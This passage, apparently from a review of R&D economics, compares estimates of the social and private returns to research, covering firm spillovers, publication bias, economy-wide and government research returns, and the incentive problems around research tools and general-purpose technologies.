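Lucking and colleagues say their results suggest $4 of social benefit for every $1 of R&D. This is a mistake, because the 4 is a ratio of two rates of return, not of benefits to costs. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a return of 57.7 cents a year is worth $11.54 if it lasts forever and $2.89 if it shrinks by 15 percent a year. Innovation Growth Lab's recent evidence review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), also concludes that social returns are well above private ones, and cites estimates of £5 to £20 of social value per £1 invested. Those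 are benefit-cost ratios, so they neither confirm nor contradict a ratio of 4 between rates of return.

### How firm is the ratio of four?

The ratio depends heavily on ψ1, the effect of a firm's research on its own output, which is small and hard to measure. The estimate is 0.015 with a standard error of 0.005, so values from about 0.005 to 0.025 fit the data. Over that range, the ratio falls from 4.9 to 3.8. The difference between samples affects the ratio more than this margin of error does. The original study found an effect of 0.043, almost three times as large, which would make the new ratio 3.2.

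The gap in percentage points avoids this weakness because ψ1 drops out when we subtract the private formula from the social one. The gap is (Y/G)(ψ2 + σγ1), or 2.345 × (0.231 − 0.043). It depends only on how much other firms learn and how much rivals lose.

An earlier version of the paper, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018), reported that the ratio of social to private returns had increased from 3 to 4. The two ratios come from different samples rather than different dates, and the newer sample contains many more small and medium-sized companies. When Lucking and colleagues let the effects vary over time within the new sample, the social return fell from 64 percent in 1985 to 61 percent in 2015 and the private return rose from 15 to 18 percent, so the ratio fell from 4.3 to 3.4. The published version describes both returns as broadly stable. Knowledge spillovers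 looked larger, and business stealing smaller, between 1995 and 2004, which Lucking and colleagues attribute to investors' enthusiasm for technology companies during the dot-com boom.

The estimates also depend on how closeness between firms is measured. The standard measure gives two firms no credit for patents in different classes, even classes as similar as "computer input/output" and "computer processing." Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen had also used a broader measure, the Mahalanobis measure, which gives partial credit for patents in different classes if the same firms often hold patents in both. It treats industries in the same way. With this measure, the three effects in the new data become 0.016, 0.269 and −0.135. Lucking and colleagues did not convert these into returns, but their formulas give a social return of about 67 percent and a private return of about 20 percent.

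The assumption that σ is one half has the largest influence. The sales estimate holds workers and machines fixed, but a firm that loses customers will cut both, so the estimate cannot test this assumption. Only the first row of the table comes from Lucking and colleagues. The other rows are calculated from their formulas with one choice changed at a time.

| Version | Social return | Private return | Gap in points | Ratio |
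|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 58% | 14% | 44 | 4.2 |
| Own-firm effect of 0.043, as in the original study | 64% | 20% | 44 | 3.2 |
| Broader measure of closeness | 67% | 20% | 47 | 3.4 |
| Effects estimated from tax changes | 70% | 13% | 57 | 5.4 |
| None of the rivals' loss is lost output (σ = 0) | 58% | 4% | 54 | 16 |
| All of the rivals' loss is lost output (σ = 1) | 58% | 24% | 34 | 2.4 |

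The gap stays between 34 and 57 points, while the ratio ranges from 2.4 to 16. People quote the ratio more often, but it is less reliable, which matters when they use it to estimate how much more a country should spend.

### Technology that firms pay for

Firms may have paid for some of the benefits measured as spillovers. If firm A licenses a coating that firm B developed, firm A's sales rise with firm B's research, and the method counts the increase as a spillover. But firm B receives a license fee, so part of the benefit belongs in its private return.

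Lucking and colleagues considered this objection in a footnote. If the license fee equals the full value of the coating, firm A is worth no more than before, so its market value shows no spillover. They add that the same holds for output if output means value added, which excludes fees paid to other firms. But this argument does not apply to their own estimate of ψ2, which accounts for most of their social return, because that estimate uses sales without subtracting the fees.

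Arqué-Castells and Spulber tested how much this matters in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (2022). They collected data on technology deals between listed US companies and, like Lucking and colleagues, used changes in tax incentives to identify causal effects. After accounting for the deals, they found a smaller gap between social and private returns than the usual method suggests. In a 2022 summary on the University of Groningen's website, Arqué-Castells said that the usual method "substantially underestimates the private return." He put the gains from trade in technology at about 10 percent of the companies' total revenue.

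Arqué-Castells and Spulber's *Widgets and wodgets* (2018), a conference presentation of the project, contains preliminary figures. The title comes from the economist Paul Romer, who wrote in 1990 that nobody may make a patented widget without permission, but any inventor may study the patent to help design a wodget. His account leaves out inventors who pay for the technology they use. Arqué-Castells and Spulber found more than 19,000 links through which one company obtained technology from another, including patent sales, licenses, joint ventures and research alliances. They then added a third pool of research to the model, that of the companies from which a firm had obtained technology, and estimated the effects on 2,049 firms between 1990 and 2014.

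Their data did not show how the two sides of a deal shared the gains, so they assumed an equal split. For the companies that supplied the least technology, the private return was 10 percent and the social return 40 percent whether or not the deals were counted. For the largest suppliers, counting the deals raised the private return from 10 to 16 percent and the social return from 60 to 66 percent. The ratio of social to private return fell from 6 to about 4, but the gap stayed at 50 percentage points. The 2022 article reports a narrower difference, so the preliminary figures are not a good guide to its size.

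If the largest suppliers captured all the gains from their deals instead of half, the 6 points added to their private return would become 12, bringing that return to 22 percent. The social return would still be three times as high, at 66 percent. On these figures, payment for technology explains part of the gap but far from all of it.

Another preliminary result is harder to reconcile with large spillovers. Firms with similar patents also tend to trade technology with each other, so closeness in technology partly reflects business relationships. Arqué-Castells and Spulber therefore looked at research by companies far away from a firm in the network of deals, where payments are unlikely to explain any benefit to the firm. They called this the "cleanest" test for true spillovers and found it hard to detect any. Distant companies may have less to teach, so the result does not rule out spillovers,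 but it leaves the size of the unpaid part in doubt. Owners also license some research tools, and the private return on those tools likewise depends on how many users pay.

### Publication bias

Even careful estimates can mislead as a group if researchers publish the high ones and not the low ones. Suppose the true private return is 14 percent. A study with little data may produce an estimate anywhere between −20 and 50 percent, and only the high estimates will be statistically significant. If authors and journals prefer significant results, the published small studies will average well above 14 percent, while large, precise studies will stay close to it. Higher estimates in less precise studies are therefore a sign of publication bias.

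Frontier Economics looked for this link in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of studies of firms in developed countries published between 1980 and 2021. The 248 direct estimates of the private rate of return ranged from −55 to 231 percent, with a mean of 24 percent. The less precise estimates were clearly higher, and correcting for this lowered the mean to 14 percent. Another 902 estimates measured the percentage effect of a firm's R&D on its output, which Lucking and colleagues call ψ1. Correcting these lowered their mean from 0.095 to 0.07, but the evidence of bias was not statistically significant.

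The correction may go too far. It assumes that unbiased estimates scatter evenly around the truth, but a research project can earn many times what the firm spends on it and can lose no more than that amount, so high estimates may reflect real successes. Journals also don't appear to be the main source of bias, since their estimates of the private return were 7.4 points lower on average than those in working papers and books. Most studies also count only the effect on output in the same year or the next, before much research has paid off. Frontier Economics therefore treats 14 percent as a minimum and considers about 20 percent defensible.

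A lower private return would by itself widen the gap, but the estimates of spillovers shrink as well. Frontier Economics reports a 2020 meta-analysis by Mehmet Ugur and colleagues, who collected 983 estimates of spillovers and 501 of the effects of firms' own research. After correction for publication bias, the effect of own research was again about 0.07. The effect of outside research was 0.04, or 0.07 for the estimates most likely to capture knowledge spillovers. In studies of individual firms, the corrected spillover effect was about as large as the effect of own research, but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

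If own and outside research each have an effect of 0.07, the social return is twice the private one under the same simplifying assumptions about equal firms. Lucking and colleagues' ratio of 4 includes business stealing in the private return and this ratio of 2 does not, so the two are not comparable. Without business stealing, their ratio would be 16, as in the table. Adding their business-stealing effect of 0.043 to the private return from the meta-analysis averages gives a ratio of (0.07 + 0.07)/(0.07 + 0.043), or about 1.2. If the spillover effect is 0.04 instead of 0.07, the ratio falls just below 1. At these ratios, private firms would be doing about the right amount of research, or slightly too much.

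That calculation mixes numbers from different samples and shows only how sensitive the result is to ψ2. Lucking and colleagues' value of 0.231 is more than three times the corrected average for knowledge spillovers. One reason to trust it more than the average is that the studies in the meta-analysis built their pools of outside research in very different ways, from patents, purchases, distance or the movement of workers, and some of those pools mix learning with business stealing. Another is that the correction gives most weight to the most precise estimates, and an estimate based on a badly constructed pool can be precise but wrong. Still, the higher value comes from one line of work with one main measure of closeness, and it may include technology that firms paid for.

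Studies that relate an industry's output to its total R&D offer a partial check, because their estimates include what the industry's firms learn from each other but exclude the business they take from each other. Frontier Economics found a corrected mean return of 12 percent in such studies, no higher than the 14 percent for single firms. The gains from learning and the losses from business stealing may therefore roughly cancel within an industry. If so, most of the gap comes from firms in other industries that use similar technology, which these studies leave out.

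Frontier Economics singled out two studies as especially careful, one by Lucking and colleagues and the other by Peter Goodridge and colleagues (2017). Goodridge and colleagues traced outside research through workers who change jobs and found effects of 0.07 for own research and 0.21 for outside research, which again gives a ratio of 4. When they traced it through purchases between industries, the effects were 0.04 and 0.25, and the ratio was about 7. Frontier Economics nevertheless advised the UK government to assume a ratio of only 2, citing poor data, unsettled methods and publication bias. It also judged the evidence too thin to support separate averages for different industries or kinds of research, so a government that wants a figure for one of them has to use the overall average.

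## How large is the gap for public research and for the whole economy?

Studies of firms measure the gains in only part of the economy and cannot trace a discovery whose main uses come decades later in an unrelated industry. Jones and Summers avoided these limits by comparing a whole country's research spending with its gains from economic growth.

### A year without research

Suppose the United States stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects, each a year late. It saves one year's research budget, but every later improvement comes a year late, so incomes stay a year behind where they would have been. American income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year over the long run, so the pause leaves people about 1.8 percent poorer in every later year.

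At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 1.8 percent of income every year forever costs as much as losing 1.8/5, or 36 percent, of a single year's income. The research budget, public and private together, averages 2.7 percent of income. Each dollar of research therefore brings 36/2.7, or $13.30, of benefits. In symbols:

benefit-cost ratio = (g/r) ÷ (x/y)

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, r is the discount rate, and x/y is research spending as a share of income. Costs and benefits both grow with the economy, so this growth cancels out of their ratio. The internal rate of return is g ÷ (x/y), or 67 percent a year. The ratio falls from 66.7 at a discount rate of 1 percent to 6.7 at 10 percent.

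This calculation doesn't require tracing individual spillovers, because national income and total research spending already account for them. Business stealing cancels out in national income. The research budget includes failed and duplicated projects, and later growth includes the gains from using basic discoveries.

However, the calculation assumes the effect of research instead of estimating it. In standard growth theory, income per person stops growing if productivity does, because each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. Jones and Summers also assume that productivity would stop growing without research spending. If that assumption is wrong, the ratio of 13.3 is wrong too, even if the data on income and research budgets are accurate.

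### Delay, capital, health and other countries

Jones and Summers varied the baseline to see how much the result would change. The table shows the main variations, each made separately.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit-cost ratio | Yearly rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | 9.6 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | 4.9 | 11% |
| One-third of growth credited to capital | 8.9 | 44% |
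| Net private investment added to the cost | 5.3 | 27% |
| All investment that raises capital per person added to the cost | 4.0 | 20% |
| Growth corrected for overstated inflation | 18.1 | 91% |
| Value of longer lives included (cautious version) | 15.8 | 79% |
| All G7 countries instead of the United States | 17.6 | 88% |

The delay of 6.5 years is an average of 3 years for product development, 6 for applied research and 20 for basic research, weighted by what the country spends on each. Delay lowers the yearly rate of return much more than the benefit-cost ratio, for the reason Griliches gave when he objected to the internal rate for hybrid corn. The ratios in these two rows are also lower than they need to be, because Jones and Summers discounted the delay at 5 percent, a choice they called conservative. Incomes grow while people wait, so the loss from waiting depends on the discount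 rate minus the growth rate, a difference of 3.2 percent in the baseline. At that rate, the ratio after a delay of 20 years would be 7.0.

How we account for capital affects the estimate most. A better microprocessor is useless until someone builds it and puts it into computers, so a country that stopped investing would not benefit from the research. If better ideas also raise the output of old machines, we can credit capital with one-third of growth, its usual share of income, and research with the rest. If every new idea needs new equipment, we have to count the equipment as a cost too. Keeping capital growing in step with income takes investment equal to 6.3 percent of income, more than twice the research budget. Including that investment gives a ratio of 4.0, which is the return on research and equipment together. The calculation cannot separate the two.

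Other corrections raise the estimate. Official price indexes tend to miss improvements in quality, so they overstate inflation and understate growth. Income also leaves out most of the value of better health. The table's health row assumes that people's health is worth a quarter of their total consumption, broadly defined, and that its value grows by 1 percent a year. If the share were one-half and growth were 2.5 percent, the ratio would be 31.9. Leaving medical research out of the cost, instead of valuing longer lives, gives a ratio of 16.7 if medical research makes up 20 percent of the total.

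Countries also use each other's research, so a calculation for one country compares some benefits with the wrong country's research spending. Treating the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, as one country reduces this error. Jones and Summers also did the calculation for the 35 members of the OECD, a larger group of mostly rich countries, and got a ratio of 31.8. That figure deserves less weight because the OECD includes Turkey, Mexico and South Korea, which probably owe much of their growth to technology that other countries had developed earlier.

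### If growth has other causes

Some productivity growth comes from neither research nor investment. At an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, output per worker kept rising without any formal investment by the owners, and people also have useful ideas on the way to work. We can correct for such growth by multiplying the ratio by the share of growth that depends on the spending. If that share is one-half, the baseline ratio falls from 13.3 to 6.7, and the ratio that includes all the investment falls from 4.0 to 2.0.

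Jones and Summers write that it is difficult to find an average return below $4 per dollar even under very conservative assumptions. This holds when their corrections are applied one at a time, but combining a 20-year delay with the one-third share for capital gives a ratio of about 3.3. Still, at a 5 percent discount rate, research would break even if it caused only 7.5 percent of growth, or 25 percent if all the investment counts as a cost. We can therefore be much more confident that research pays for itself than we can be in any particular ratio.

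All of these figures are averages, because the calculation compares the whole budget with none at all. To estimate the marginal return, Jones and Summers needed a theory of how research produces growth, and they used this one:

growth of productivity = δ × A^(θ−1) × L^σ

δ (delta) is a constant, A is the level of productivity already reached, and L is the number of researchers. σ (sigma, unrelated to the σ in the firm-level formulas) measures how much faster productivity grows when more people do research at the same time. It is below 1 if they get in each other's way. θ (theta) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they make research easier, as a new tool might, and negative if the easy discoveries are already gone. The marginal ratio then equals the average ratio multiplied by

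σ ÷ (1 + (σ − θ) × g/r)

Nobody knows θ, so Jones and Summers tried values from −0.75 to 0.75 and chose σ each time to fit observed growth. The marginal ratio ranged from 3.7 to 11.4. At a θ of zero it is 9.0, about two-thirds of the average ratio. It is lowest when past discoveries help later research most, because if growth is still steady in that case, adding researchers must achieve little, and σ must be small.

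These results assume that research effort grows by 2 percent a year, a rate Jones and Summers took from the growth of the labor force. If effort has grown by 4 percent a year, the marginal ratio at a θ of zero falls from 9.0 to 5.2. So the marginal return may well be less than half the average return but still several times the cost.

### How much do innovators keep?

Comparing budgets with growth gives no private return, so it cannot measure the gap by itself. In 2004 William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, estimated the innovators' share from how much profits in American business rose when productivity rose. Profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept the value of their improvements, whereas competition would pass that value on through lower prices. He concluded that between 1948 and 2001 innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations, and that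 consumers received most of the rest.

Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep 2.2 percent of the social benefit counts only profits above a normal return on investment, so it leaves out the income that repays the research. People sometimes infer from it that the social return is about 45 times the private one, which overstates the gap. Out of the baseline benefit of $13.30 per dollar spent, innovators would get 29 cents of extra profit. If they also recover that dollar, they receive $1.29, about a tenth of the social benefit. Nordhaus also treated all productivity growth as the product of innovation. Some of it came from public science and from practice on the job, which no innovator could have charged for, so the share that innovators keep of their own contribution is probably higher.

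### Do public grants help firms that did not receive them?

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the calculation by Jones and Summers combines government research with all other research. The return on public research may be higher than the average because governments fund work that firms avoid, or lower because officials choose badly. Governments also do not sell most of their findings, so they have no private return in the usual sense. Researchers have instead compared what the recipients of public money gain with what others gain.

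The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants in a way that makes the effects of its funding easier to study. Scientific committees score applications in their own fields, and separate institutes for cancer, heart disease and so on then fund them roughly in order of score until the money runs out. A score that wins a grant at one institute may fail at another. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2019) used these differences as a natural experiment, comparing research areas that had received more or less money for similar work. They traced grants to company patents through the scientific papers the patents cite, and found that another $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology firms.

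That is good evidence of cause and effect, but a patent may protect a blockbuster drug or nothing of value, so the number of patents alone does not give a rate of return. Patent data also show that the benefits are often indirect. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites a 2017 study by Li and colleagues in which only about 7 percent of NIH grants led directly to a patent within 15 years, while about 33 percent were linked to one indirectly, through citations.

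Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan came closer to measuring the gap by studying US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add their own money to a federal grant, so firms with similar projects receive different amounts depending on their state. According to Innovation Growth Lab, Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the department's funding announcements with the descriptions of patent classes and looked for additional patents on related subjects. This let them find spillovers to inventors who never cited the funded work, which made up about half of all the spillovers.

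Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent by a grant recipient, other inventors produced three more. They estimated that recipients captured 25 to 50 percent of the value, so the total value was 2 to 4 times the recipients' share. This range is similar to the firm-level ratios, but it measures value by patents, and the recipients had not paid for all of the research themselves. The result also depends on the assumption that states that match grants do not encourage related inventions in other ways.

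Arnaud Dyèvre (2024) compared public and private research directly. He matched patents to the accounts of listed American companies and measured each company's exposure to public research. When an agency's budget fell, companies whose technology was close to the agency's work lost more than others. His second source of chance variation was that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others. Fieldhouse and Mertens report his main result, which is that spillovers to other firms from public research were two to three times as large as those from private research. Dyèvre also attributed about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between 1950 and 2017 to the decline in federal research spending.

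His sample contains only listed companies, and patents don't capture everything that firms learn from public science. He also excluded the industries most exposed to government contracts, such as aerospace, so that changes in government purchases wouldn't distort the results. The estimate of two to three times therefore applies to firms less exposed to government contracts, and it is a ratio of spillovers, not of full social returns.

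### Government research and national productivity

Andrew Fieldhouse of Texas A&M University and Karel Mertens of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the full social return in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025). They collected the research budgets that Congress had approved since the Second World War for the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. They read the history of each large budget change to find those that neither the state of the economy nor earlier news about technology could explain. They then followed American productivity for 15 years after each one.

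Increases in nondefense research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. A 1 percent rise in the government's R&D stock eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 percent. Part of this gain came from roads, schools and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. After removing that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated the direct effect at 0.11 percent.

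This estimate converts to a rate of return in the same way as in the studies of firms. The government's R&D stock averages about 6.6 percent of national income, so a dollar of it yields roughly 0.11/0.066, or $1.67 of output a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a yearly return of 140 to 210 percent, depending on the method. They also estimate that nondefense government research accounts for at least one-fifth of business productivity growth since World War II.

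They could not obtain a reliable figure for defense research. Secrecy may keep its results from spreading, or the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear.

The main weakness is that the result comes from a limited number of large budget changes in one country. Most of the additional nondefense money went to NASA, so the estimate relies heavily on the space program. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied NASA's contracts during the race to the Moon and found lasting growth in local manufacturing but no lasting rise in local productivity. Kantor and Whalley's method would miss benefits that spread across the whole country, so the two findings can both be right. Still, a government that plans to spend more on medicine or mathematics should be careful about using a return estimated largely from space spending.

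Fieldhouse and Mertens checked whether their estimated return of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense government research is plausible given other estimates. Since 1947, firms have funded about 54 percent of American research and governments about 46 percent. If all research returns an average of 67 percent, as in the baseline by Jones and Summers, and private research returns 55 percent, as in the 2013 study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, then government research must return about 81 percent. Given that average for government research, the 171 percent return on nondefense research that Fieldhouse and Mertens prefer implies a return of about 10 percent on defense research. At the top of their range, defense research would return −22 percent, which they doubt.

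The agreement between the studies in this check depends on which economy-wide rate one chooses. The check uses the baseline rate, which assumes no delay. With the middle estimate of a 6.5-year delay, the return on all research is 20 percent instead of 67, and the same arithmetic gives government research an absurd return of about −21 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens call these calculations back-of-the-envelope and warn that the three methods differ.

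Other countries also benefit from American public research. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) followed productivity in 69 countries after the same changes in American research budgets. New funding equal to 1 percent of the federal R&D stock raised foreign productivity by about 1 percent after 12 years. The gains were largest in poorer countries that do little research of their own, perhaps because they import American machines and medicines or have less old equipment to replace. De Souza and colleagues estimated that the world's total gain from nondefense research is about twice the gain to the United States.

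This is an estimate of a gap if we treat the American public as the payer. The payer receives about half of the total, so even a government that considers all its citizens has a reason to fund less research than would be best for the world. De Souza and colleagues regard the ratio of two as a lower bound because they left out many countries. The estimate does not independently support the earlier result, since both rely on the same budget changes. Productivity is also hard to measure in many of the countries that appear to gain most.

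### Does basic research spill over more than applied research?

Nelson expected firms to capture less of the benefit as research becomes more basic. Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velde tested this with data on French firms, which report basic and applied research separately. They found, as Nelson had predicted, that firms active in more industries spent more on basic research. They then built a model of the whole economy and chose its spillovers so that simulated firms behaved like the real ones. In the model, basic research produces larger and broader spillovers than applied research, and a uniform research subsidy encourages too much applied work.

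They inferred the spillovers from what firms chose to fund. If French firms do basic research for another reason, such as attracting good scientists, the estimate would be inaccurate. The model is better evidence for the direction of Nelson's argument than for any particular size of the gap.

Defense spending gives a rough comparison of research with development. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, about 86 percent of the federal defense R&D budget has gone to development, 11 percent to applied research and 3 percent to basic research. The nondefense budget changes they studied raised productivity and brought larger increases in basic research. This fits the view that research spills over more than development, but secrecy around defense work would produce the same pattern, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

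Larger spillovers also don't guarantee a higher return, because basic research takes longer to pay off. Jones and Summers used a delay of 20 years for basic research, 3 years for development, and a 5 percent discount rate. On those assumptions, a basic project must bring more than twice the yearly benefit of a development project to be worth the same today. A firm would discount the delay more heavily if it had to borrow at a higher rate, and it would probably capture less of the eventual benefit.

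### Which figures can be compared?

| Source | Research covered | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucking and colleagues | Listed US firms | 58% social, 14% private | Yearly output from the next dollar |
| Jones and Summers | All US research | 67% | Average yearly output per dollar, without delay |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US government, nondefense | 140–210% | Yearly output from the next dollar |
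| De Souza and colleagues | US government, nondefense | About 2 | World's gain divided by US gain |
| Nordhaus | All US innovation | 2.2% | Share of value kept as extra profit |
| Myers and Lanahan | Energy grants to small firms | 25–50% | Share of value captured, judged by patents |
| Dyèvre | Public and private | 2 to 3 | Public spillovers divided by private spillovers |
| Azoulay and co-authors | NIH grants | 2.7 | Additional company patents per $10 million |

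The social return on firms' research and the return on government research are the most comparable estimates. Both measure the output from another dollar of research, and both assume that research capital loses about 15 or 16 percent of its value each year. The government return is 2.4 to 3.6 times the firm return, close to Dyèvre's two to three. Some of the difference arises because the firm estimate covers the output of listed companies, while the government estimate covers the output of all businesses.

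At a discount rate of 5 percent, these estimates make a dollar of public research worth less than a dollar of research in general, even though 140 to 210 percent is far above 67. Jones and Summers assume that a dollar of research raises output forever, while the benefit in the estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens shrinks by about 16 percent a year. A return of 67 percent forever is worth $13.30, whereas one that starts at 140 to 210 percent and shrinks each year is worth $6.70 to $10. Innovation Growth Lab gives the 140 to 210 percent alongside its £5 to £20 per £1, and readers who take both as totals would wrongly conclude that public research brings only £1.40 to £2.10 per £1.

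The shares that innovators keep are not comparable with each other either. Nordhaus measured extra profit against everything consumers and producers gained. Myers and Lanahan compared the patents of grant recipients with those of other inventors, so the Myers and Lanahan figures leave out buyers who gain from a lower price. The patents that followed NIH grants cannot be compared with any of the rates of return unless someone decides what a patent is worth. The Sloan Foundation's *Call for Letters of Inquiry* (2026) invited studies that would narrow the range of estimates. For now, only the studies of firms estimate both a social and a private yearly return for the same research. The economy-wide and government figures are social returns alone, and subtracting a firm's private return from them would not give the gap for either.

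## Why might the gap be larger for research tools, or smaller?

Much of the benefit of a research tool comes from later research and goes to people who never use the tool. Suppose a university laboratory develops a test that helps drug companies choose better compounds. The companies earn 100 more, and patients and other companies gain another 300. If the companies pay the laboratory 40 percent of their extra earnings, it receives 40 out of a total benefit of 400. The ratio of social to private benefit is 4 for the companies' research but 10 for the test. Even a laboratory that collected the whole 100 would have a ratio of 4, because the companies won't pay for benefits that go to others.

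David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, argued that this kind of spillover explains much of the high return on academic research. In his account, a few discoveries have payoffs large enough to raise the average social return well above what firms earn on their own research, and these payoffs come from new research tools spreading widely and quickly. One of his examples is the computer simulation of molecular structures, which drug designers use. However, he gave no estimate, and his examples are all successes, so they leave out the tools that nobody used.

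### Paying the toolmaker without taxing the user

In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Scotchmer (1991) pointed out that most economists who studied patents had looked at each innovation in isolation, although almost all progress in high technology builds on earlier innovations. An innovator whose work makes a later product possible has a claim to some of that product's profit, but every dollar the first innovator receives reduces the later one's incentive to invest.

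Suppose the test costs the laboratory 80 to develop. A drug company can then spend 110 to develop a drug that earns 200. Together the two projects earn 10 more than they cost, so both are worth doing. The laboratory has a patent on the test, and the two sides split the gain from agreeing on a license equally. The license fee depends on how much they have already spent when they negotiate.

| When they negotiate | Amount at stake | License fee | Laboratory's profit | Company's profit |
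|---|---|---|---|---|
| After developing the test and the drug | 200 | 100 | 20 | −10 |
| After developing the test only | 90 | 45 | −35 | 45 |
| Before spending anything | 10 | 85 | 5 | 5 |

A company that gets a license only after the drug is ready loses money, so it will insist on a license before it starts. The laboratory can foresee that it would then recover only 45 of the 80 it spent on the test, so it never develops the test. Without a patent, it would recover nothing. Only an agreement made before either side has spent anything makes both projects profitable.

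Such an agreement requires the laboratory to know who will use the test and what for. That is realistic when one company commissions a test for one disease, but not when researchers will use a dataset ten years later for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) emphasize in *Intellectual Property* that the best design of patents and copyrights depends on how easily owners and users can make contracts.

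Charging for a tool also does more harm than charging for an ordinary product. David describes two losses when the owner of a dataset charges more than the cost of supplying it. One is the underuse that Arrow described, and the other is the loss of discoveries that researchers would have made with the data. The second loss is hard to observe because researchers who expect a difficult negotiation may drop a project before approaching the owner. David therefore notes that a low number of failed negotiations does not show that licensing works well.

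### One supplier and many users

The license example has only one user. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) analyzed technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make their users' own research more productive. Their examples of these general-purpose technologies were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Steam engines drove machines through belts and shafts, so factories had to group the machines near the source of power. With small electric motors, owners could put each machine where the work required it, but they had to redesign their factories to benefit.

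General-purpose technology is a broader category than research tools, since it includes inventions like the steam engine, which is mainly used to produce goods. But improving either kind raises the return on other people's research, which is the property that matters most here. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that Griliches had described hybrid corn in similar terms, as "the invention of a method of inventing," because breeders used it to develop better corn for particular regions. Griliches's estimate for hybrid corn, the best-known early estimate of a social return, may therefore be partly an estimate for a research tool.

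In their model, one supplier decides how much to improve the technology, and each user decides how much to spend on its own research. A better technology makes the users' research more profitable, and users whose research is further along will pay more for it. But each side ignores the other's gain, so both invest too little.

In a made-up example of how this happens, a company can spend 150 to improve a microscope that 20 laboratories use. The improvement is worth 5 to a laboratory that carries on as before and 15 to one that spends 6 on adapting its methods. If the company and all the laboratories invest, the benefits are 20 × 15 = 300 and the costs are 150 + 20 × 6 = 270.

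If the company charges each laboratory a fixed percentage of its gain, it needs at least 50 percent of the 300 to cover its cost. But adapting raises a laboratory's gain by 10 and costs it 6, so a laboratory will adapt only if it keeps at least 60 percent. The company can therefore charge at most 40 percent, which doesn't cover its cost. If no laboratory adapts, the improvement is worth only 100 in total, less than it costs, so the company does not make it.

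Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found that no plausible pricing rule gives both the supplier of a technology and its users the right incentive to innovate. If the supplier sells at the cost of production, users have the right incentive, but the supplier earns nothing from improving the technology. If it charges each user the most that user would pay, the supplier has the right incentive but users have none. Monopoly is therefore not the main cause of the problem, and stronger patents for the supplier may discourage users from doing research.

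The users also depend on each other. A laboratory that buys more microscopes gives the company more reason to improve them. Those improvements benefit the other 19 laboratories, but the buyer does not consider their gain when it decides how many to buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary sales between supplier and users lead to "too little, too late" innovation by both.

Contracts can do better than ordinary sales. In the microscope example, a flat fee of 8 per laboratory, agreed in advance, would bring the company 160 and leave each laboratory with a gain of 1 after the fee and its own costs. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg accept that a binding contract could solve the problem, but each user would prefer that others negotiate it and pay for the improvement. The flat fee works here because all 20 laboratories are alike, and a laboratory that gained only 12 before costs would refuse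 to pay it.

The model predicts that private returns are too low on at least one side, but not by how much. The effect is probably weaker for tools that serve only a few specialists, because fewer users benefit from each other's demand.

### Documentation and upkeep

A shared dataset is of little use if nobody records how the measurements were made or corrects the errors. David wrote of a "systematic underprovision" of the documentation and annotation that public databases need to stay accurate and up to date. He did not develop the point, but his account of how science rewards researchers suggests an explanation. Scientists receive a basic salary and can earn promotion, prizes and reputation by being first with a result. Correcting the labels in someone else's dataset would not earn them these rewards, so they have less reason to do it.

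Recognition from other scientists gives researchers some reason to create tools. Scientists judge how important each other's results are, and they value what helps their own work. David argued that this directs researchers toward results with large spillovers to other research. A scientist who introduces a widely used method may become famous for it, and that fame is part of the private return even though it does not appear in any company's accounts. Maintaining a tool brings much less recognition than inventing one, so the gap is probably wider for maintenance.

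Datasets do not wear out with heavy use as machines do. David observed that data often become more accurate as more researchers examine them. Users may therefore do some of the upkeep for free, though someone still has to collect and check their corrections.

### Tools that makers can sell

Instruments such as microscopes are easy to sell, and so are reagents (chemicals used in experiments), which laboratories have to buy again when they run out. The makers of these tools can easily exclude people who don't pay, so they can collect part of the benefit from every user.

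Makers of digital tools can also exclude people, even without patents or copyright. Gallini and Scotchmer mention encryption, secrecy agreements with customers, and the business strategies of companies that sell access to databases. A program that becomes more useful as more people adopt it may capture a whole market. Some of these methods have social drawbacks, such as keeping useful information secret.

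Even a published method may be hard to copy. David points out that much knowledge about research techniques, such as how to grow a particular line of cells or build a new kind of laser, exists only in the heads of the people who use them. Others have to visit or hire these people, who can therefore earn something from what they know.

A toolmaker can earn more than its tool is worth to society. If two drug companies are racing for the same patent, each may pay 20 for an instrument that would put it ahead. If both buy one, neither gains a lead. The maker earns 40, but society gains only a slightly earlier drug, which may be worth less than 40. Business stealing among a tool's users thus raises its maker's private return.

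### Users who build their own tools

Somebody may also build a tool because they need it. Riggs and von Hippel (1994), in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation*, examined 64 innovations in Auger and ESCA instruments, which analyze the chemistry of solid surfaces. Users tended to develop the innovations of high scientific importance, and manufacturers those of high commercial importance.

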